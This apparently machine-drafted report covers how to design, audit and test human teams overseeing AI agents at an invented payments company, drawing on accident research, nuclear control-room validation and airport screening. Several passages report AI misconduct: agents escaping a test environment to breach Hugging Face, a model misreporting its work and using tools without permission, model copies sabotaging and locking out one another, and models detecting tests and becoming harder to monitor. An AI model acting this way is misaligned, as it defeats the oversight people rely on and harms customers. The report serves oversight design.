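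Cappelli and colleagues wanted computer simulations of the harm mismanagement can cause. Building one would require an account of how an organisation becomes vulnerable while everything seems fine. The best-known accounts come from three researchers outside socio-cognitive engineering.

### How organisations become vulnerable

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished active failures from latent conditions in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the work, such as a pilot or a reviewer, and it has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a flaw that designers or managers introduced earlier and that may do no harm until it combines with other events.

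Pilots landing the B-17 bomber in the Second World War sometimes retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches were identical and next to each other, so he attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other. According to Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, a review of research on human error, this and related work almost eliminated such mistakes. They add that people in safety-critical industries still commonly blame human failure for 50% to 90% of accidents, and use such figures to justify stricter rules and punishments.

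In the invented deployment, the speed bonus and the lack of any route for release notes to reach reviewers were both latent conditions. An auditor could have found them before a fraudster exploited them. However, every organisation has many flaws, and an investigator who looks for latent conditions after an accident will always find some, so the auditor should explain how each one could contribute to a particular loss, such as an unauthorised payment.

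In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, who helped to develop cognitive work analysis, described how people's behaviour gradually migrates towards the limit of acceptable performance. As Read and colleagues summarise it, this happens because management presses people to be efficient and people themselves prefer less effort. People notice costs and workload every day, but may not know where the safety limit is until they have crossed it.

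Suppose the head of operations cuts the number of reviewers on duty from eight to seven, which hardly affects waiting times. A second cut, to six, leaves the reviewers with too little time for about 90 flags a day, and customers complain. The reviewers start spending three and a half minutes on each flag instead of four. The average wait drops back below two minutes and the complaints stop. The company now has a quarter fewer reviewers on duty, and they spend an eighth less time on each flag, although nobody decided to lower the standard.

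Software monitoring faces the same pressure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Managers can see that overhead in every budget, but not the incidents the monitoring prevented.

Rasmussen's model mainly describes how people move towards the limit of safe operation, but with AI agents the limit can also move closer. If an update makes forged invoices harder to recognise, a team may no longer be safe even if it works exactly as it did last month.

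In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who saw warnings and explained them away, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe flight after that made further damage easier to accept.

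The evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so stricter enforcement of those rules would not have saved the crew.

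The invented company could make the same mistake with its automated monitor. Suppose it approves any new version of the agents if the monitor's catch rate stays within three percentage points of the rate for the previous version. Four releases could lower the rate from 90% to 78% without anyone breaking the rule. If reviewers still caught 80% of the harmful actions the monitor flagged, the team would stop about 6.2 harmful actions a day instead of 7.2. The company can prevent this by comparing every release with the original 90%. At NASA, more than four years passed between the first damaged seal and the disaster, but a company that updates its agents every few weeks could approve four such releases in a few months.

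### Can a well-run team avoid serious accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good management cannot prevent every serious accident in some systems. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, with little slack to stop one failure from causing the next. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because each adds more ways for parts to interact.

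Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, trained constantly and kept backups. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. The organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one story from this research, a seaman on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

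Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the safety record to support the high-reliability researchers, but found many near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was in fact a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, part of a system meant to make the weapons safer. At another base, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

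The theories lead to different expectations for an AI oversight team.

| Question | Perrow's theory | High-reliability research |
|---|---|---|
| What will cause the worst losses? | Combinations of small faults that nobody foresaw | Often problems that someone noticed but the organisation ignored |
| Will a second monitor help? | Perhaps not, since it adds faults of its own and reviewers may relax | Yes, if it works independently of the first |
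| Will training and open reporting help? | With minor losses, but they cannot rule out the worst | With both minor and serious losses |
| What should the company change first? | The system, through fewer permissions, lower payment caps and longer holds | The organisation, through practice, spare staff and rewards for reporting |

Disasters are too rare for counting them to settle the question. Both theories are also hard to refute, because Perrow did not say when an accident would happen, and an organisation that has a disaster can lose the label "high-reliability".

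Near misses are more useful evidence. For every harmful action that the company caught late or by luck, an investigator could ask whether anyone already knew about the faults involved and whether a safeguard helped cause it. If somebody had reported the main fault in 30 cases out of 40, the company should first improve how it handles reports. If most cases began with an unforeseen interaction between the agents, the monitor and the payment system, better reporting would have prevented few of them. The investigator should also count similar warnings that were not followed by harm, because after an accident almost any earlier email can look like a missed warning.

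Until it has that evidence, the invented company should follow Perrow on actions that nobody can undo. An aircraft carrier crew can practise the same landing thousands of times, but reviewers may face a different system next month, so the company can't rely on practice as much. Limits on permissions and payments protect customers even when the team fails in an unexpected way. The company should still encourage open reporting, because it costs little and the company needs it to learn about near misses.

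### Auditing the invented company

An audit should begin by establishing who can stop the system. Under the task statement, the duty manager has this power, but the auditor should check by asking whoever is on duty at three in the morning to halt payments in a test environment. The night manager may lack the right login and have to wake an engineer.

The delay in stopping an AI system includes the time a person takes to decide to stop it. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That figure excludes the time before the instruction, when the person responsible may hesitate for an hour.

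The auditor should next find out how much ordering a halt would hurt the person who gives the order. Suppose that halting payments costs the company $50,000 and that failing to halt them during a real attack costs $500,000. The company should then halt payments whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%. But if a needless halt would hurt the duty manager's career as much as a missed attack, the manager has reason to wait until the chance is above 50%. When the chance is between 10% and 50%, waiting is therefore better for the manager but worse for the company.

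The company can narrow this gap by treating any halt that follows the surge plan as a correct decision, even if it proves needless. It can also make some halts automatic. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. After an automatic halt, a manager has to justify restarting the system rather than stopping it. Some automatic halts will be needless, so they best suit the most dangerous actions.

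Bad news also has to reach the person who can act on it. If warnings go through three people and each passes on 80% of what they hear, only about half will arrive. For three recent problems, the auditor could record when an employee first knew and when the duty manager found out. The reviewers need a direct route to the duty manager, and the chief executive should ask each week about the problems the team missed as well as its costs.

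The reporting lines in the task statement create two conflicts of interest. The head of engineering is in charge of updates to the agents and also measures the monitor's catch rate before each release, so a poor result would delay their own launch. The head of operations is responsible for both the number of reviewers and the decision to keep the agents running. These conflicts can affect their judgement even if both are honest. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the board that investigated the accident criticised NASA for making its safety staff depend on the shuttle programme for money.

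The invented company should therefore give the catch-rate test to the head of compliance, with a separate budget and direct access to the board. The drawback of this independence is that compliance staff know less about the agents and hear about changes later. Engineers should help them design the test but should not decide whether the monitor has passed. A company too small for this could pay an outside firm to run the test.

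Finally, the auditor needs indicators that would reveal drift before a serious loss.

| Indicator | Sign of drift | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each flag | It falls while the kinds of flag stay the same | A better screen saves time |
| Share of known harm that customers found first | It rises | Customers have begun to check more carefully |
| Exceptions to safety rules, such as a release without a catch-rate test | They become routine or continue past their end date | One unusual project needed several |
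| Concerns that staff raise | They fall almost to zero | The company has fixed the common problems |
| Cancelled practice sessions | They rise in a busy month and stay high | Several trainers are ill |

The company should compare these figures with those from the team's first months, because comparing each month only with the month before would hide a slow decline. It should also keep the figures out of bonus calculations. A reviewer whose pay depended on the time spent on each flag could leave flags open for longer.

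Most of the audit concerns people and authority, so an update to the agents won't make it obsolete. Repeating it every six months would probably be enough, provided someone checks the indicators every week.

### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing, and describes it as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

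The company stopped the launch even though the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On the audit's questions, this looks encouraging because bad news reached someone who could stop the launch. Comparing the model with its predecessor also exposed a decline that a team focused only on new abilities might have accepted.

But one stopped launch cannot show how often OpenAI stops launches when it should. Outsiders don't know how many other models raised similar concerns and went ahead, who made the final decision, or how close the test results were to the company's limit. Cancelling a release also doesn't settle how staff may use the model internally, though *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after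 release.

The decision also followed an alarming summer, when OpenAI had little reason to feel safe. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident as a sign of growing risk, along with preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI will face a harder test if it has a quiet year and then finds a similar problem shortly before a launch.

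On the day the news broke, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Before the Challenger launch, managers instead wanted engineers to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Nimrod review showed that even in aviation, people can write a safety case after they have already made up their minds.

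### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public a few days after the company shelved the model. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

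OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

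The researchers reject this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models open to monitoring. They say he consulted his managers, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang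 had received the email access for recruiting and had asked to have it removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a news leak about AI designs that are harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. METR declined to comment. To judge the case, an outsider would need the messages the researchers sent, the rules in force at the time, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel records private, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking its account.

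Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had rarely enforced, and managers may have been quicker to enforce it against people whose work was inconvenient. No public evidence settles either point.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that staff who don't know what is allowed will become afraid to speak. This is plausible, since employees who can't tell which conversations with METR might get them fired have a reason to avoid all of them. But the three have an interest in describing the harm as serious, and nobody outside OpenAI has figures on whether staff now raise fewer concerns. OpenAI could publish such figures and, as the letter asks, set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

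### Legal protection for staff who raise concerns

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports by employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

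The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so talking to one does not by itself count as a protected report. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any industry, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to public bodies or to people with authority inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US senators introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry.

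From August 2026, the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act's human-oversight duty for high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a reviewer who reports poor oversight before then may not be reporting a breach.

These laws would probably do little for the invented company's reviewers. The company may never have trained a frontier model, and a reviewer who reports that colleagues are skipping an eighth of their checks is not reporting a crime or a catastrophe. But managers need this kind of information most.

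The company should therefore write its own policy that names the people inside and outside the company whom reviewers may tell about a concern, and states which customer details reviewers must remove first. If a manager wants to dismiss someone on the oversight team, a board member outside that manager's chain of command should approve the decision, and the company should give the employee its reasons in writing. Written reasons would make it harder to punish someone for an unwelcome report. They would also help the company defend itself if the employee had mishandled information.

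## Testing whether the team works

An audit can show that the duty manager has a working login at three in the morning, but not whether the reviewers would notice an attack at that hour or whether the manager would stop the agents in time. To find out, the company has to test the team on cases whose right answers it already knows. The nuclear industry does this by simulating emergencies, and airports by adding false threats to ordinary work.

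### Validating a nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies that apply to build or run a reactor to test the control room's equipment, software, procedures and operators together. NRC staff judge the test using the criteria in the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012). The test takes place after the designers have checked the displays and controls against what operators need and fixed any significant problems.

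The people who run the test must have had no part in the design. The participants must be real operators, and the company may not choose its best crews. They receive normal training but do not rehearse the test scenarios.

The scenarios run on a simulator that reproduces the control room, including its noise, lighting and delays. They must not favour textbook accidents. The NRC wants some to include a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period, night work, and faults that no procedure fully covers, such as a burst tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would reveal it have also failed. Test staff play the people operators would telephone, and answer from a script.

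For each scenario, the company must specify in advance what it will measure and the limit for an acceptable result. It can base the limit on an engineering requirement, the performance of existing systems or expert judgement. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, while diagnostic measures, such as workload, help explain the result. If a pass/fail measure reveals a problem, the company must resolve it before the design is accepted.

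The limits should be set before the test, so that a company can't watch a crew take 12 minutes and then decide that 12 minutes is fast enough. Langer, Lazar and Baum see the same danger in audits of AI oversight, because with hindsight a company could defend almost any arrangement as the best possible (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

The NRC also asks for a record of the test's limitations. One of its examples is that a simulator may lack the conflict between productivity and safety that operators face in a real plant. That omission would be serious for the invented team because a bonus for speed helped cause the missed flag, so the team's exercise should keep the usual targets and the visible queue.

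### A night exercise for the invented team

The company could hold the exercise in a copy of its software with dummy accounts. The eight reviewers and the duty manager scheduled for that night would take part while another crew handles the real flags. Compliance staff would run the exercise because they did not design the team's screens or procedures.

| Time | Event | What the observers record |
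|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Flags arrive at the normal rate, and nearly all are harmless | Whether reviewers still check the customer's request |
| 02:30 | Flags double to 167 an hour. Many of the new ones involve the same invoice format, and some of those invoices are forged | Who first reports the pattern, and when |
| 02:56 | The number of flags in the past hour passes 120 | Whether the duty manager starts the surge plan |
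| 03:10 | A caller playing a senior executive says that a halt will cost $50,000 and asks the manager to wait until morning | Whether the manager halts payments anyway |
| After the halt | The caller demands an immediate restart | Whether the manager waits for an engineer to agree |

The system holds flagged payments throughout, but the monitor will miss some of the forged invoices, so delay still costs customers money. The company could require the manager to call in extra reviewers within 10 minutes of the count passing 120. It could also require that someone order a halt to payments within 20 minutes of the first report of the pattern, and that payments stop within a minute of the order. If nobody reports the pattern by 03:00, the team fails the test.

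On another night, the flags should double because of an ordinary end-of-month rush, with no shared fault behind them. The right response is to call in reviewers and keep the agents running. Without this second scenario, a manager who halted payments at every surge would pass the test.

A third exercise could start with an automatic stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company would need to know what its own duty manager does after such an alert.

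These exercises are good at exposing faults such as a missing login or an unclear rule, but the company can run too few of them to measure reliably how often the team succeeds. Its 55 reviewers make up about seven crews. Even if all seven passed, the company could be 95% confident only that a crew would pass at least 65% of the time.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have run seeded tests for decades with threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get one. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false item.

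The largest study of whether projection scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners with higher projection scores were more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

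Average projection scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only a small part of its library each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Screeners have also reported spotting test images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters by showing 83 screeners images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the false item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Easy bags with little in them, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, distorted the results far more. Excluding them lowered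 the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

The invented company should therefore worry at least as much about making its seeded flags hard enough as about disguising them. Disguise still matters, because reviewers would soon notice if every test involved a new customer with no payment history. The company could take a real past payment, change only the account number, and show the original to one reviewer and the altered version to another. If reviewers block both versions equally often, they are reacting to something other than the fraud. In Britain, the outside contractor QinetiQ creates the false items for airports and checks the quality of the images. The company could likewise have someone outside the review team write its tests and retire each one after a few uses.

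Seeded flags also need practical safeguards. The system must cancel a seeded payment even if the reviewer releases it, and someone must reply as the customer if the reviewer asks a question.

### What seeding does to attention

Adding 40 seeded flags a day to the invented team's 2,000 would raise the harmful share from 0.45% to 2.4%. This should make reviewers less reluctant to block, which is one reason airports use projection. But the measured detection rate would apply only while the seeding continues. Seeded flags would also outnumber real harmful ones by more than four to one, so reviewers might start to treat every fraud they find as a test. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no false item.

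The company should space its seeded flags at random, because a cluster could make the team look more alert than it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious failure makes people careful only briefly.

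Studies of X-ray screeners partly support the one-hour reviewing blocks proposed for the invented team. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre, reports a four-month field study in which 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if officers could stop when their concentration faded. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* describes a simulation in which officers maintained their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. These results may not apply to reading flags, which is a different job from searching an image, but a month of seeded flags would probably be enough to detect a fall of seven percentage points between the first and second halves of a block.

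### How many seeded flags the company needs

If reviewers catch a share p of harmful flags, the chance that they catch n in a row is pⁿ. A team that catches exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so if a team catches all 29, the company can be 95% confident that the team's true rate is at least 90%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 flags without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

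| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Flags needed with no misses | Time at 40 a day | Flags needed with one miss allowed | Time at 40 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% detection | 29 | Under a day | 46 | 1.2 days |
| At least 99% detection | 299 | 7.5 days | 473 | 11.8 days |

A single miss considerably lowers the detection rate the company can claim. With one miss in 29, that rate is about 85% instead of 90%. With one in 299, it is about 98.4%.

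The company also has to decide beforehand how many misses to allow. If it plans for 29 flags but extends the test to 46 after one miss, a team with a true rate of 90% has a 7.2% chance of passing instead of 4.7%. Extending the test after every miss would raise the chance further.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good teams. Reviewers who catch 95% of harmful flags would catch 29 in a row only 23% of the time. The invented team would almost certainly fail even if it met its 80% target. It would learn more by estimating its detection rate. If reviewers caught 960 of 1,200 seeded flags in a month, the company could estimate that rate at 80%, plus or minus about 2.3 percentage points.

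All of this assumes that the seeded flags are independent and resemble real attacks. Thirty copies of one forged invoice amount to little more than one test. The overall detection rate can also be high even if the team misses every case of one type of harm. Showing 99% detection for each of the four types in the task statement would take 1,196 flags over 30 days, and the AI system may change before the test ends.

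Judging individuals with this test takes much longer. Each of the 55 reviewers would see about five seeded flags a week. At the airport, screeners needed about 100 projected images before their scores roughly separated strong performers from weak ones, and an average of 214 before the scores were reliable enough to justify consequences such as extra training. At five a week, reviewers would reach those totals in about 20 and 42 weeks. The company should use the results to improve the screen and the training, but should not base anyone's pay on them.

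Seeded flags measure only the reviewers. To test the monitor as well, the company has to insert harmful actions before the monitor checks them.

### Measuring results instead of activity

A company can easily count how busy its team is, but those counts don't measure whether the team catches harmful flags. If 9 of 2,000 flags are harmful, perfect reviewers would approve 99.55% of the 2,000. Reviewers who blocked nine flags at random would have the same approval rate and close the same number of cases.

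| What the company wants to know | Measure of the team | Measure of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team catch harm? | Share of seeded harmful flags blocked | Cases closed |
| Does it leave legitimate work alone? | Share of harmless flags wrongly blocked | Approval rate |
| Can it stop harm quickly? | Time from the first visible sign to the last harmful action | Average time per flag |
| Do difficult cases reach the right person? | Share of seeded difficult cases that reviewers escalate correctly, and the number of needless escalations | Total escalations |

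The invented company can measure wrong blocks by asking the customer about each blocked payment. Wrong blocks are harder to measure at an airport, where screeners also reject bags for harmless items such as oversized bottles.

Activity measures can still help explain a result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the people who caught defects spent more of their time not typing, so software that rewarded constant activity would have favoured those who missed them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output and also reading individual cases closely, because a high correction rate may not be a good sign.

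A team can also do harm by intervening. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI models as supervisors of other agents, scores them on the net damage they prevent and on how often they interrupt runs that would have succeeded. The invented company could score its night exercise the same way, by subtracting the losses caused by needless blocks and halts from the losses the team prevented. *READY or Not* (2026) also reports how much human work oversight requires, along with reliability and cost, for a particular combination of people and AI.

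### No published test of a trained team

No published study appears to have tested a trained team of reviewers and managers who oversee AI agents. The closest experiments, such as Anthropic's permission study, tested people individually, with no duty manager to call. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

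Cost is one likely reason. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which are cheap but can pass an ineffective team, with experiments in which overseers watch a system for a set period and have to catch its errors. Such experiments need specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. That seems too lenient for a team that guards payments, because a checklist result can be clear and still wrong. At the invented company, a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and a training course, but not that reviewers catch fraud. Seeding 40 flags a day would test that and take reviewers less than three hours in total.

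The company should also give the same seeded flags to a second AI model working alone. *READY or Not* cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If the model catches more fraud than the reviewers without blocking more legitimate payments, the company should reconsider which flags need a person. The company has no earlier team's results to compare with those from the night exercise, so it has to base its initial pass marks on expert judgement and the losses it can accept.

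## Keeping the design valid when the AI system changes

Any test of an oversight team uses one particular version of the AI system. After an update, the error estimates, staffing plan and training could all be based on a version that customers no longer use.

### How fast AI systems change

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The models changed less than the number of releases suggests. Neon, the fourth, scored 61 on the testing firm's index of general ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier model in the series. But Neon took about 21 minutes per task, while Carbon took about 36. If the invented company switched from Carbon to Neon, its agents would work about 1.7 times as fast. If customers gave them enough work to fill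 the time, the company's 2,000 flags a day would become about 3,400, more than the 2,880 its eight reviewers can clear.

Larger changes build up over months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons for the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

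By comparison, a candidate for a licence to operate an American nuclear reactor usually trains at the plant for 18 to 24 months, then takes an exam lasting about two weeks, according to the NRC. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five to nearly seven times during that training. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the trainee started, the best models at the time of the exam could do tasks of 32 to 100 hours.

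### What the methods assume

Researchers developed most methods in socio-cognitive engineering and human factors for a stable, well-understood work domain. They assumed that what analysts learn about the work before designing the team will still be true when the team uses the design. This assumption has five parts.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Tasks stay the same | The Sharples task model and the Delft use cases |
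| Analysts know the types of failure | STPA's loss scenarios and the choice of cases for seeded tests |
| Error statistics carry over | SPAR-H, staffing formulas and the monitor's measured catch rate |
| Training outlasts the equipment | Operator licensing, practice sessions and learning on the job |
| The supervised system does not react to being watched | Field studies, simulations and night exercises |

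**Tasks.** As agents become more capable, customers give them longer and less familiar jobs. A reviewer who used to compare one payment with one request may have to judge a payment made midway through a two-day project. The company cannot fully study the reviewer's new work in advance because of the envisioned world problem.

A new version of an AI system may fix old mistakes and make different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of often conflicting code changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. A supervisor who had learned to look for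 abandoned work would have found little of it with the newer models, and might not have noticed that the agents were hardly working together.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without being told about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another's work. With the two older models, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But copies of the most capable models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and Anthropic warns that such models can take forceful actions more quickly. A team that judged a new version only by how its jobs ended could miss harm done along the way.

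Copies of one model are also likely to share a new type of failure from the first day. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name.

**Error statistics.** A better model can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these "negative flips" and studies them in six updates of freely downloadable models. No single warning sign predicted them best across all the updates, and they were not simply the cases that were hardest for the old model or those where it was least confident. The company cannot work out from the old version's record where the new one will fail, so it has to test the new one.

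An average can hide these flips. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure them with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

Researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000 examples. Every new classifier performed better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

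The invented company could use the same score for its automated monitor. Suppose the old monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful test actions and a new one catches 92. If the new monitor catches all ten that the old one missed, it catches only 82 of the 90 that the old one caught, so its compatibility score is 82 ÷ 90, or 0.91. The catch rate has risen, but any extra safeguards the engineers built around the ten old misses now cover actions the new monitor already catches, instead of the eight it newly misses.

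A change in the agents can also lower the catch rate of an unchanged monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, warns that some of this loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of these properties.

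**Training.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not assume that an operator's skill at one plant carries over to another. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, a licence is valid only at the plant where the operator trained and passed the tests. It lasts six years, with a test of practical skills every year and a full requalification programme every 24 months. This works because the plant stays largely the same between tests. An update to AI agents can be like moving the reviewers to a different plant, but their desks and screens stay the same, so they may not realise that anything has changed.

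AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models now often consider that they may be in a test. The company should therefore give more weight to its agents' behavior in ordinary use than in staged exercises. Seeded tests of reviewers are less affected, because people write those cases.

### How an update misleads reviewers

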